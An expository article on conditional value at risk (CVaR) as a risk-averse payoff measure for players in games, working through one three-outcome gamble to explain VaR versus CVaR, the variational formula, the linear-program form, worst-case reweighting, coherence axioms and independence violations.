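# Conditional value at risk as a payoff measure for players in games, and how fast its sample estimates converge

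## What CVaR measures

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) scores an uncertain payoff by its average over a chosen fraction α of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent. It began in finance as a way to limit losses on investment portfolios, and game theorists now use it in place of the mean for players who care most about bad results.

### Random payoffs and games

A random payoff X is a number, determined by chance, that a player will receive, and higher values are better. Its distribution lists the possible values with their probabilities. In the example used throughout, X is 100 with probability 0.90, 40 with probability 0.06 and −200 with probability 0.04. The mean is 0.90·100 + 0.06·40 + 0.04·(−200) = 84.4. The α-quantile of X is the smallest value x for which the probability of a payoff of x or less is at least α. In the example, the 0.02-quantile is −200 and the 0.50-quantile,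 or median, is 100.

Players seldom know a distribution exactly, but they may have independent samples from it, meaning past draws that did not influence one another.

In a game, each player picks an action, and everyone's payoff depends on the combination of actions, called a strategy profile. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) also lets payoffs depend on a random state ξ that no player controls, such as next season's demand for a product. A player may use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random, for example taking one action with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. An equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, though two players might still gain by changing together.

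### Why a player might not maximise the mean

"Gain" depends on how we compare random payoffs, which have no natural order. For example, it isn't obvious whether a sure 80 is better or worse than the example gamble. Random payoffs are usually compared by their means. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) describes the usual justification, which is to imagine the players repeating the game and count each player's long-run average payoff. Every finite game then has an equilibrium, whereas some have none if players must settle on single actions.

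A player who takes a gamble only once can't rely on good results to offset bad ones over many plays. Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi (2020), in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games*, illustrate this with smartphones. Samsung could absorb a recall of its Galaxy Note 7 that cost an estimated 3 billion dollars, and Amazon survived the failure of its Fire Phone. A firm worth 500 million dollars would have to stake most of what it owns to enter the same market. A large positive mean payoff does little to help that firm, since one bad result would stop it from playing again.

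Yekkehkhany and colleagues propose a different remedy from CVaR, in which each player chooses the action most likely to turn out best in a single round. This rule accounts for how often an action wins but not for how badly it loses. The example gamble beats a sure 80 in 90 percent of rounds, so a player following the rule would choose it. Maximizing the mean gives the same choice, since the gamble's mean is 84.4. Both choices would stay the same even if the player considered a 4 percent chance of losing 200 ruinous.

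The argument from rare play is limited because long-run averages are only one way to justify maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also discusses representation theorems, which derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences and apply even to a single choice. A player who dreads losing 200 can still maximise expected utility by giving that loss a very low utility. CVaR instead leaves the payoffs unchanged and puts more weight on the bad ones. It therefore makes most sense when payoffs are money or another measured quantity. If they are utilities that already include the player's fear of loss, applying CVaR counts that fear twice.

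### From VaR to CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the payoff, the threshold that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest:

VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

The outcome −200 has a probability of only 0.04, so at α = 0.05 the threshold moves up to the next outcome and VaR is 40. VaR would still be 40 if the −200 were −2,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, consider this a very serious shortcoming. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, are less critical, because a measure that ignores the extreme tail can be more reliable when that tail is badly estimated. VaR can also penalize diversification.

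CVaR replaces the single threshold by the average of all the thresholds from 0 up to α:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) · ∫₀^α VaR_u(X) du

In the example VaR_u is −200 for u up to 0.04, then 40 for u up to 0.10, and 100 after that. The integral is just a sum of stretches, each with its length multiplied by its height:

- at α = 0.10: (0.04·(−200) + 0.06·40) / 0.10 = −5.6 / 0.10 = −56
- at α = 0.05: (0.04·(−200) + 0.01·40) / 0.05 = −7.6 / 0.05 = −152

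If the worst outcome were −2,000, the second figure would drop to −1,592. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that this average of quantiles equals their definition of the tail mean for any distribution, continuous or not, provided the negative part of the payoff has a finite mean. CVaR is also the maximum over thresholds z of a simple expression in z, and most computation uses that formula.

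### An outcome that straddles the cut

When a payoff X has a continuous distribution, so that no single value has positive probability, CVaR is the mean of X given that X is at or below VaR. This is a common shorthand definition of CVaR, but it fails in the example. At α = 0.05, VaR is 40, and the outcomes at or below it are −200 and 40, with mean (0.04·(−200) + 0.06·40) / 0.10 = −56. That mean covers the worst 10 percent of cases instead of the worst 5 percent. Leaving out the 40 gives a mean of −200, which covers only the worst 4 percent.

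The outcome 40 straddles the 5% cutoff, so only part of its probability counts toward the CVaR. If each outcome occurs exactly in proportion to its probability, a hundred rounds include four at −200, six at 40 and ninety at 100. The five worst rounds are the four at −200 and one of the six at 40, and their average is (−800 + 40)/5 = −152.

Rockafellar and Uryasev describe this as splitting an "atom" of probability, an atom being a single value that has positive probability. Their rule for finitely many outcomes, turned from losses into payoffs, goes as follows. Put the outcomes in order from the worst, x₁ < x₂ < …, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and let x_k be the first at which the running total of probability reaches α. Every outcome before x_k keeps its full probability, and x_k gets whatever is left of α:

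CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) · [ p₁x₁ + … + p_{k−1}x_{k−1} + (α − p₁ − … − p_{k−1}) · x_k ]

The outcome x_k is VaR, so CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the mean of all strictly worse outcomes. In the example the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, which again gives 0.2·40 + 0.8·(−200) = −152. Sarykalin and colleagues consider six equally likely outcomes and a tail probability of 5/12, so the tail covers two and a half outcomes. The two worst outcomes get weight 2/5 each and the third worst gets 1/5.

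The error in the shorthand can be very large, and it depends abruptly on α.

| α | VaR | Mean of X given X ≤ VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| 0.04 | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| 0.05 | 40 | −56 | −152 |
| 0.10 | 40 | −56 | −56 |
| 0.11 | 100 | 84.4 | −41.8 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 84.4 | 68.8 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

A player who chose α = 0.11 and used the shorthand would unknowingly maximise the plain mean, since every outcome is at or below a VaR of 100. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR, unlike the shorthand, varies continuously with α for every distribution. They avoid the word "conditional" in their name for it because, in general, CVaR is not the mean of X conditional on any event defined by the value of X. The example illustrates this, since no set of its outcomes has a probability of 0.05.

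### Between the worst case and the mean

The last column of the table rises from −200, the worst payoff, to 84.4, the mean. For any payoff, CVaR at α = 1 is the mean, because the worst fraction then includes every outcome. Lowering α never raises CVaR. As α approaches 0, CVaR falls towards the worst possible payoff, or without limit if the payoff has no lower bound. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR equals the worst payoff once the probability of that payoff exceeds α, and in this example CVaR is −200 for every α up to 0.04.

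A smaller α makes the player more cautious. For α of 0.10 or more, CVaR in the example is 100 − 15.6/α. This exceeds a sure 80 only if α is above 0.78, so α must be fairly close to 1, where CVaR equals the mean, for a player to prefer the gamble. Gangwani and Sinha add a second parameter, γ, between 0 and 1, and define a blended payoff as (1−γ) times the mean plus γ times CVaR. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the gamble's blended payoff is −33.8.

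How much CVaR adds to the mean and standard deviation depends on the shape of the distribution. It adds nothing for a normally distributed payoff, because CVaR is then the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 2.06 at α = 0.05. The example has a standard deviation of about 59.8, and a normally distributed payoff with the same mean and standard deviation would have a CVaR of about −39. The example's true CVaR is −152 because its distribution is lopsided, with a small chance of a large loss and a capped gain.

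### Names, signs and levels

Sarykalin and colleagues credit the name CVaR to *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999). Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted a quantity that investors could minimise more easily than VaR. Their 1999 paper covered only distributions without jumps, and they gave the general definition in 2002. Related quantities had appeared earlier in stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with random data. In the same period as Rockafellar and Uryasev's work, Acerbi and Tasche defined expected shortfall and showed that it is identical to CVaR.

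Other names for CVaR include average value at risk, tail VaR and mean shortfall. The 1999 paper gives the last two as synonyms for CVaR, which is correct for distributions without jumps, but the 2002 paper uses them for the two versions of the tail mean that do not split the probability of the outcome at the cutoff.

Signs and levels cause more trouble than names. Much of the finance literature works with losses, where a high number is bad, and labels the tail by what lies outside it, so that Rockafellar and Uryasev's usual levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to α = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Papers on games differ among themselves. Gangwani and Sinha use payoffs, while Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games*, have players who minimise the CVaR of their costs. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players* (2016) combines losses with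 a small level, so that level 1 means indifference to risk and lower levels mean more caution. The same gamble, at the same degree of caution, comes out as follows:

| Source | Random quantity | Level for the worst 5 percent | Score of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangwani and Sinha | payoff | 0.05 | −152 |
| Acerbi and Tasche | payoff | 0.05 | 152 |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | loss | 0.95 | 152 |
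| *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players* | loss | 0.05 | 152 |

Replacing the loss with −X, replacing a level such as 0.95 with α = 0.05, and changing the sign of the answer converts a result from losses to payoffs. Minimising becomes maximising and inequalities reverse, so CVaR, which is never below VaR for losses, is never above it for payoffs. The formulas below are for payoffs, and α is the size of the tail.

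The two definitions of VaR can still differ after Rockafellar and Uryasev's is converted from losses to payoffs. In the example, at α = 0.10 exactly, any number from 40 to 100 separates the worst tenth of the distribution from the rest. The definition above gives a VaR of 40, while Rockafellar and Uryasev's gives 100. CVaR is −56 under both.

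## The variational formula and the worst-case reweighting

CVaR also equals the highest value that a simple expression reaches as a threshold z varies:

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z + (1/α)·E[min(0, X − z)] }

Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced this formula in their 1999 paper, stating it for losses. *Distributionally Robust Games via Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) uses the payoff version as its definition of CVaR.

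min(0, X − z) is zero when the payoff X is at least z, and otherwise it is minus the shortfall z − X. One can read the expression as a contract in which the player receives a sure z and pays 1/α per unit of shortfall. A higher z increases the sure payment but makes shortfalls larger and more frequent.

In the example gamble, only the outcome −200 falls short of z = 40. The shortfall is 240 with probability 0.04, so its mean is 9.6. Dividing this mean by α = 0.05 gives 192, and the expression equals 40 − 192 = −152, the same CVaR as before.

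### Why the maximum equals CVaR

This expression, denoted G(z), is concave in z. For any fixed payoff X, min(0, X − z) is the lower of two straight lines in z, so it is concave. Averaging over payoffs and adding z preserve concavity. Any local maximum of G is therefore also a global maximum.

We can find that maximum from the slope of G. If z rises by a small amount h, the sure payment grows by h. The shortfall also grows by h when X ≤ z and stays at zero when X > z + h, so the mean shortfall grows by about h·P(X ≤ z). The slope of G just to the right of z is therefore 1 − P(X ≤ z)/α. Lowering z instead gives a slope of 1 − P(X < z)/α just to the left. The two slopes differ, and G has a kink at z, only when X equals z with positive probability.

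For very low z the slope is close to 1, and for very high z it is close to 1 − 1/α, which is negative if α is below 1. So G rises and then falls. It is highest where the left slope is at least zero and the right slope is at most zero:

P(X < z) ≤ α ≤ P(X ≤ z)

The smallest z that satisfies this is the α-quantile, or VaR. In the example at α = 0.05, the slope of G is 1 below −200, 0.2 from −200 to 40, −1 from 40 to 100, and −19 above 100. G rises from −200 at z = −200 to −152 at z = 40, then falls to −212 at z = 100.

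At α = 0.10 the slope of G between 40 and 100 is 1 − 0.10/0.10 = 0. G is therefore −56 on the whole interval, and every z from 40 to 100 is a best threshold. The two definitions of VaR give the endpoints, 40 and 100.

It remains to show that the height of G at its peak is CVaR. Let v be VaR at level α, and draw a number u evenly from 0 to 1. Then VaR_u has the same distribution as X. Since VaR_u never decreases as u grows, it is at most v for u up to α and at least v after that. Only the stretch up to α contributes a shortfall:

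E[min(0, X − v)] = ∫₀^α (VaR_u − v) du

Dividing by α gives the average of VaR_u over u from 0 to α, minus v. Adding v back gives (1/α)·∫₀^α VaR_u du, which is the definition of CVaR.

This proof works for any payoff with a finite mean. At α = 1, G(z) is the mean of the smaller of X and z, so it rises toward the ordinary mean as z grows. If the payoff has no upper limit, G(z) never reaches the mean, so "max" in the formula should be "sup", the least upper bound.

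Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 proof uses one-sided slopes, as above, so it covers distributions with jumps. They also point out that no such formula holds for the two versions of the tail mean that include either all or none of the probability at the cutoff.

Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, connects the formula to quantile regression, an existing statistical method for predicting a quantile instead of a mean. The statistician picks the forecast z that minimises the mean of a penalty, which is X − z when the payoff X beats the forecast and (1/α − 1)·(z − X) when it falls short. The best forecast is the α-quantile, and the smallest mean penalty is the mean payoff minus CVaR, which in the example is 84.4 − (−152) = 236.4. Rockafellar remarks that researchers in quantile regression paid little attention to this minimum value because they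 were interested in the quantile.

### Choosing an action and a threshold together

A player who compares many possible actions faces a different payoff distribution, and usually a different quantile, under each one. Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the quantile again every time. The variational formula makes this unnecessary, because the player can search over the action and z at the same time:

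max over actions of CVaR = max over actions and z of G

This holds because maximising over two variables together gives the same answer as maximising over one and then the other. For any action, a poorly chosen z can only understate CVaR. In the example, z = 0 gives −160, a lower bound on −152.

If the payoff in every state is concave in the player's choice, as a linear payoff is, then G is jointly concave in the choice and z, so every local maximum is a global maximum. This need not be true of VaR, and Rockafellar and Uryasev cite examples in which VaR has several local optima.

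CVaR is the maximum value in the formula, and VaR is the point where that maximum is reached. When α moves from 0.10 to 0.11 in the example, the maximum goes from being reached everywhere between 40 and 100 to being reached only at 100, while its value changes only from −56 to −41.8. Rockafellar and Uryasev consider this the fundamental reason why CVaR behaves better than VaR, since in optimisation generally the best value changes more smoothly than the best solution when the problem changes.

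### The linear program

With finitely many states and payoffs that are linear in the choice, maximising CVaR is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly even at large sizes. Let state k have probability p_k, let y be the player's choice (such as the shares of money in several investments), and let r_k(y) be the payoff in state k. The program has one extra variable s_k for the shortfall in each state:

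maximise z − (1/α)·(p₁s₁ + … + p_N s_N)

subject to, for every state k,

- s_k ≥ z − r_k(y)
- s_k ≥ 0

together with any linear limits on y, such as shares that are non-negative and add up to 1. The constraints require only that s_k be at least the shortfall. But a larger s_k lowers the objective, so at the optimum each s_k with positive probability equals the shortfall exactly. With 1,000 states the program has 1,001 variables beyond the choice itself. The returns need not follow a normal distribution or any other special one.

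For a small case, suppose the player who holds the example gamble can buy insurance. Each unit costs 6 and pays 100 if the outcome is −200. A unit pays out 4 on average, so a player who maximises the mean buys none. With y units, the three payoffs are 100 − 6y, 40 − 6y and −200 + 94y. At α = 0.05 the program is:

maximise z − 18s₁ − 1.2s₂ − 0.8s₃

subject to

- s₁ ≥ z − (100 − 6y)
- s₂ ≥ z − (40 − 6y)
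- s₃ ≥ z − (−200 + 94y)
- y, s₁, s₂, s₃ ≥ 0

The solution is y = 2.4 and z = 25.6, with no shortfalls. The payoffs become 85.6, 25.6 and 25.6. CVaR rises from −152 to 25.6, while the mean falls from 84.4 to 79.6.

The best amount of insurance, 2.4 units, makes the two worst outcomes equal. Beyond that amount, 40 − 6y becomes the worst outcome. The sorted-outcomes formula therefore has to treat amounts below and above 2.4 separately, while the linear program needs no sorting and no rule for ties. Optimal choices often produce ties like this one, even if the original outcomes were all different, because linear programs have solutions at corners, where several constraints hold with equality.

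Rockafellar and Uryasev show that a player can also use CVaR as a constraint, maximising something else, such as the mean, while keeping CVaR at or above a floor. They also allow several floors at different levels of α, each with its own threshold and shortfall variables. If the insured player wants the highest mean with a CVaR of at least 0, the best choice is about 2.05 units, which gives a mean of about 80.3.

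Current software, such as the optimisation package mpi-sppy, still uses this construction. The package's documentation, *Risk Management (CVaR)*, describes adding one excess variable per scenario and one shared variable to handle a weighted sum of expected cost and CVaR. The blended payoff has the same form with the sign reversed.

### CVaR as a worst-case mean

CVaR has a third form, in which an imaginary adversary changes the probabilities. The adversary may multiply the probability of each outcome by any factor from 0 to 1/α, as long as the new probabilities q₁, …, q_N still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest mean payoff that the adversary can achieve:

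CVaR_α(X) = min over q of q₁x₁ + … + q_N x_N, where 0 ≤ q_k ≤ p_k/α and the q_k sum to 1

At α = 0.05 the cap is 20 times the original probability. The adversary raises the probability of −200 from 0.04 to 0.8, the most the cap allows, and puts the remaining 0.2 on the next worst outcome, 40. The rule for finitely many outcomes gave the same weights, so the mean is again −152.

| α | Cap 1/α | Weight on −200 | Weight on 40 | Weight on 100 | Worst-case mean |
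|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | −152 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | −56 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 68.8 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 84.4 |

The variational formula yields a short proof. Take any weights q that obey the cap and any threshold z. Then, summing over the outcomes k:

Σ q_k x_k = z + Σ q_k (x_k − z) ≥ z + Σ q_k min(0, x_k − z) ≥ z + (1/α)·Σ p_k min(0, x_k − z) = G(z)

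The first inequality drops the outcomes above z, which can only add to the sum. The second replaces q_k by its cap, which makes the remaining terms as negative as possible. So every mean the adversary can produce is at least as high as every value of G. The mean equals G(z) if the adversary puts no weight above z and the full cap on every outcome below z. This is possible when z is VaR, because the outcomes below VaR receive at most 1 in total under the full cap, and the rest of the weight can go on VaR itself.

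For a fixed choice y, the adversary's problem is also the dual of the linear program, a companion problem with the same optimal value. A solver that maximises CVaR therefore finds the worst-case probabilities as a by-product. For a general distribution, a random factor Q between 0 and 1/α with mean 1 replaces the separate weights, and CVaR is the lowest value of E[QX] over all such Q. Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin derived this set of factors in the work behind *Generalized Deviations in Risk Analysis*. Rockafellar's 2007 tutorial prints the cap as 1/α, but α there is a level such as 0.95, so the cap should be 1/(1 − α).

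The reweighted probabilities determine how much the player will pay for insurance. Before buying any, the player values a payment in the bad outcome as if that outcome had probability 0.8. A unit of insurance that pays 100 in that outcome is then worth 80, so the player would buy it at any price below 80, even though it pays only 4 on average.

We can also use the weights to prove that a choice is optimal. With 2.4 units at a price of 6, the two worst outcomes tie, so the adversary can split the weight between them without changing the mean. One split puts 0.06 on the outcome that the insurance covers and 0.94 on the other. Under those weights, a unit's expected payout equals its price, so the mean payoff is 25.6 however many units the player buys. Since CVaR never exceeds the mean under any permitted weights, no amount of insurance can raise it above 25.6.

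For the blended payoff, the adversary controls only a share γ of the weighting. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the weights on −200, 40 and 100 are 0.42, 0.13 and 0.45, the averages of the true and worst-case probabilities. The mean under these weights is −33.8, which matches the direct calculation.

### Distrust of the probabilities or dislike of bad outcomes

The worst-case form suggests a second reason to maximise CVaR. A player might care only about the mean but doubt the probabilities, and so prepare for the least favourable distribution near the stated one. Rockafellar offers this as one motivation for considering alternative distributions. In one example, Gangwani and Sinha take two equally likely states and let the probability of one lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The CVaR cap allows exactly that range when 0.5/α = 0.7, that is, when α = 5/7.

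A game between CVaR maximisers can be described as a distributionally robust game, in which each player maximises the mean payoff under the worst distribution in a set. Other coherent utility measures also lead to such games, with different sets. The worst distribution can differ between players, so two players who agree on the stated probabilities can act as if they held different ones. If one firm loses money when demand is high and its rival when demand is low, the first firm's worst case puts more weight on high demand and the rival's puts more on low demand.

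CVaR resembles a well-known model in economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, show that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if they held a convex set of probability distributions and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. Apart from degenerate cases, the preferences determine the set uniquely. CVaR takes the same minimum over a particular set, determined by one stated distribution and the number α, and averages payoffs instead of utilities.

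The resemblance does not show that a CVaR maximiser doubts the stated probabilities. Nehring (2016) argues that a representation theorem compactly redescribes a class of behaviour without explaining it, and he discusses Gilboa and Schmeidler's model as an example. Two players may both pay 79 for the insurance above, one because she suspects that the bad outcome is far more likely than 4 percent, and the other because she accepts the 4 percent but cares only about the worst 5 percent of cases.

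They should diverge as evidence arrives, however. Someone whose caution comes from doubt has reason to move α towards 1 as data confirm the stated probabilities, whereas someone who simply dislikes bad outcomes has no such reason. Gangwani and Sinha prefer to treat α as a statement of preferences for a related reason. They argue that sets built from a distance between distributions mix a player's attitude to risk with statistical uncertainty, which makes it hard to attribute a change in the equilibrium to either.

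For small α, preference is also a more believable reading than doubt about the probabilities. At α = 0.05, the permitted distributions include some that give zero probability to the outcome 100, whose stated probability is 0.90. Few people with even modest data would take such a distribution seriously, but many careful people plan around the worst 5 percent of cases. Doubt about the probabilities is a more natural explanation for larger values of α, such as 5/7.

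Even as a model of doubt, CVaR covers only mistakes about the probabilities of outcomes the player already considers possible. The adversary multiplies the player's probabilities, so an outcome with probability zero stays at zero. If the player's list of outcomes stops at −200 when a loss of 2,000 is possible, no value of α will bring that loss into the calculation.

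## Why CVaR is coherent, and what coherence does not settle

Some ways of scoring a random payoff with a single number lead to absurd choices. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four conditions for a sensible score and called any measure that meets them coherent. CVaR meets all four, whereas VaR fails one. But the mean and the worst possible payoff also meet all four, so coherence doesn't determine how cautious a player should be or whether CVaR is a reasonable preference.

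### The four axioms

The 1999 paper measures risk, so a lower number is better. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, restate the axioms for payoffs, and Gangwani and Sinha use a version of that list for games. If ρ(X) is the score of a payoff X, a coherent utility measure satisfies:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
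- Translation equivariance: ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) + a for any sure amount a.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(tX) = t·ρ(X) for any t > 0.
- Concavity: ρ(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≥ λρ(X) + (1−λ)ρ(Y) for any λ between 0 and 1.

The 2002 paper uses superadditivity, ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), instead of concavity. The two are equivalent given positive homogeneity, because X + Y is twice the average of X and Y.

Monotonicity means that a player never turns down a payoff that is at least as good as the alternative in every state. The common rule of scoring payoffs by the mean minus the standard deviation violates it. Suppose a player who uses this rule is offered a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 9.95, so the ticket scores −8.95, below the 0 from having no ticket, and the player refuses it. Ruszczyński and Shapiro (2004), in *Optimization of Convex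 Risk Functions*, show that subtracting any positive multiple of the standard deviation can violate monotonicity if events can be arbitrarily unlikely.

Translation equivariance means that adding a sure bonus of 50 to a gamble raises its CVaR by exactly 50. The example gamble's CVaR at α = 0.05 would rise from −152 to −102. The player's ranking of gambles therefore doesn't depend on how much money they already have.

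Positive homogeneity is harder to accept. Multiplying the stakes of the example gamble by 100 also multiplies its CVaR by 100, from −152 to −15,200. A firm that can absorb a loss of 200 but not one of 20,000 might want a measure that falls faster than the stakes grow. Föllmer and Schied dropped this axiom and studied the wider class of convex risk measures, which is also the main subject of Ruszczyński and Shapiro's paper.

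The concavity axiom applies to mixing payoffs within each state, as when someone puts half their money in each of two assets. It doesn't cover tossing a coin to decide which asset to buy.

The proof that CVaR satisfies all four axioms uses the worst-case form, in which CVaR is the lowest mean payoff over all reweightings that multiply each state's probability by a factor from 0 to 1/α. The weights are assigned to states, not payoff values, so the same reweightings apply to every payoff. Let E_q be the mean under a permitted reweighting q.

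- If X is at least Y in every state, then E_q[X] ≥ E_q[Y] for every q, so the lowest mean of X is at least the lowest mean of Y.
- E_q[X + a] = E_q[X] + a, because the weights add up to 1. The lowest mean therefore also rises by a.
- E_q[tX] = t·E_q[X], so the lowest mean is also multiplied by t.
- E_q[λX + (1−λ)Y] = λE_q[X] + (1−λ)E_q[Y] ≥ λCVaR(X) + (1−λ)CVaR(Y). This holds for every q, including the one that gives the mix its lowest mean.

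The last inequality is strict when no single reweighting is the worst one for both payoffs. CVaR rewards diversification because it applies one worst-case reweighting to the whole mix instead of a separate one to each payoff.

### Every coherent measure is a worst-case mean

None of these four proofs uses the cap of 1/α, so the lowest mean over any set of distributions is coherent. Ruszczyński and Shapiro also prove the converse, that every coherent measure is the lowest mean over some set of distributions. With finitely many states, the argument takes four steps and uses each axiom for one purpose.

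1. Take any payoff X. Since ρ is concave, some plane touches its graph at X and lies on or above it everywhere else. So there are weights q_k with ρ(Y) ≤ ρ(X) + Σ q_k(Y_k − X_k) for every payoff Y.
2. Put Y = tX. By positive homogeneity, (t−1)ρ(X) ≤ (t−1)Σ q_k X_k. This holds for t above 1 and for t below 1, so ρ(X) = Σ q_k X_k, and the inequality in step 1 shrinks to ρ(Y) ≤ Σ q_k Y_k.
3. Let Y pay 1 in state k and nothing elsewhere. By monotonicity its score is at least ρ(0) = 0, so q_k ≥ 0.
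4. Let Y be a sure 1 and then a sure −1. By translation equivariance the scores are 1 and −1, which forces the weights to add up to exactly 1.

The weights are therefore probabilities. Under them, the mean of X is ρ(X), and every payoff's mean is at least its own score. Collecting such weights for every X gives the set. With infinitely many states, the theorem also needs a mild continuity condition.

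Without positive homogeneity, the adversary in Ruszczyński and Shapiro's theorem may choose any distribution but must add a penalty to the player's mean payoff that depends on the distribution. Positive homogeneity makes every penalty either zero or infinite, so the adversary is limited to the set of distributions with zero penalty.

The theorem allows any set of distributions, so coherent measures can differ widely. A set that contains only the stated distribution gives the mean, and the set of all distributions gives the worst case. Gangwani and Sinha also study the mean-semideviation measure, which subtracts from the mean a multiple, at most 1, of the average shortfall below the mean. With the multiple at 1, the example gamble scores 70.4, compared with a mean of 84.4 and a CVaR of −152 at α = 0.05.

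The blended payoff, with its weight γ on CVaR, is also coherent, because the mean and CVaR both satisfy the axioms and a weighted average of two scores that satisfy them does too. Ruszczyński and Shapiro derive its set of distributions, in which each state's probability may be multiplied by a factor between 1−γ and 1−γ+γ/α. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the factors run from 0.5 to 10.5. Unlike CVaR alone, the blend never gives a state zero weight when γ is below 1.

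### Why VaR is not coherent

VaR satisfies monotonicity, translation equivariance and positive homogeneity but not concavity. For example, suppose α = 0.05 and two independent assets each pay 0 with probability 0.04 and 1 otherwise. Each asset has a VaR of 1, because it fails with probability less than α. A player who puts half the money in each gets 0 with probability 0.0016, 0.5 with probability 0.0768 and 1 with probability 0.9216. At least one asset fails with probability 0.0784, which is more than α, so VaR falls to 0.5.

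| | One asset | Half in each |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | 1 | 0.5 |
| CVaR | 0.01·1 / 0.05 = 0.2 | 0.0484·0.5 / 0.05 = 0.484 |

For VaR to be concave, the mix must score at least 1. A player who maximises VaR would put everything in one asset and accept a 4 percent chance of getting nothing, even though the mix cuts that chance to 0.16 percent. A player who maximises CVaR would choose the mix.

Whether VaR rewards diversification depends on the shape of the payoff distributions. When payoffs are jointly normal and α is below one half, VaR is the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so it rewards diversification.

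### How far CVaR moves when payoffs change

Coherence also limits how much a score can change when the payoffs change a little. Suppose X and Y differ by at most d in every state. Then X ≤ Y + d everywhere, so by monotonicity and translation equivariance CVaR(X) ≤ CVaR(Y) + d. Swapping X and Y gives the opposite inequality, and together they give

|CVaR_α(X) − CVaR_α(Y)| ≤ the largest difference between X and Y in any state

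This proof uses only two axioms, and it therefore also works for VaR. CVaR satisfies a further bound that VaR does not:

|CVaR_α(X) − CVaR_α(Y)| ≤ (1/α)·E|X − Y|

To prove that CVaR(X) and CVaR(Y) differ by at most (1/α)·E|X − Y|, let q be the worst reweighting for Y. CVaR(X) is at most E_q[X], which equals CVaR(Y) + E_q[X − Y]. Since q multiplies no probability by more than 1/α, the last term is at most (1/α)·E|X − Y|. Swapping X and Y gives the same bound on CVaR(Y) − CVaR(X).

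The bound based on the mean difference is tighter than the one based on the largest difference when payoffs change a lot in rare states, and looser when they change a little in many states. Suppose that in the example gamble the payoff drops from 100 to −900 in a state of probability 0.001. The largest difference is 1,000, so the first bound only limits the change in CVaR to 1,000. The mean difference is 1, so at α = 0.05 the second bound limits it to 20. CVaR falls by 18.8, from −152 to −170.8.

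VaR can jump after a negligible change in the payoff distribution. At α = 0.10 the example's VaR is 40. If the payoff in a state with probability one in a million changes from 40 to 100, the probability of a payoff of 40 or less falls just below 0.10, so VaR rises to 100, while CVaR rises by only 0.0006.

For the blended payoff, the bound multiplies the mean difference by 1−γ+γ/α instead of 1/α. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, this factor is 10.5 instead of 20, so blending in the mean roughly halves the player's sensitivity to rare changes.

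### Independence and Yaari's alternative

Concavity and the other coherence axioms are conditions on a score, while expected utility theory starts from conditions on preferences. CVaR violates one of the most important of these, the independence axiom. Under that axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a 70 percent chance of A to a 70 percent chance of B, if the other 30 percent is the same in both cases.

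Let A pay 0 with probability 0.25 and 3 with probability 0.75, let B pay 1 for certain, and let α = 0.5. The worst half of A's outcomes consists of 0 with probability 0.25 and 3 with probability 0.25, so A's CVaR is 0.25·3/0.5 = 1.5. B's CVaR is 1, so a player who maximizes CVaR prefers A. Suppose each option is replaced by a lottery that gives that option with probability 0.7 and pays 0 otherwise. The mixed A pays 3 with probability 0.525, and its CVaR is 0.025·3/0.5 = 0.15. The mixed B pays 1 with probability 0.7, and its CVaR is 0.2·1/0.5 = 0.4, so the player prefers the mixed B.

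The added 0 takes up 0.3 of the 0.5 probability that the player averages over. Only 0.2 remains for the part of the gamble that has probability 0.7, so the player evaluates that part at a level of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, instead of 0.5. A beats a sure 1 only when α is above 0.375, so the player now prefers the sure 1. Mixing in a bad outcome therefore makes a CVaR maximiser more cautious about the rest of the gamble.

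Many people violate independence in experiments, but this does little to justify CVaR, because the best-known violation is the opposite of the one CVaR produces. People often choose a sure prize over a larger one that is merely likely, then switch to the larger prize when both probabilities are reduced in proportion. A CVaR maximiser never makes this switch, because reducing the probabilities only makes the maximiser more cautious.

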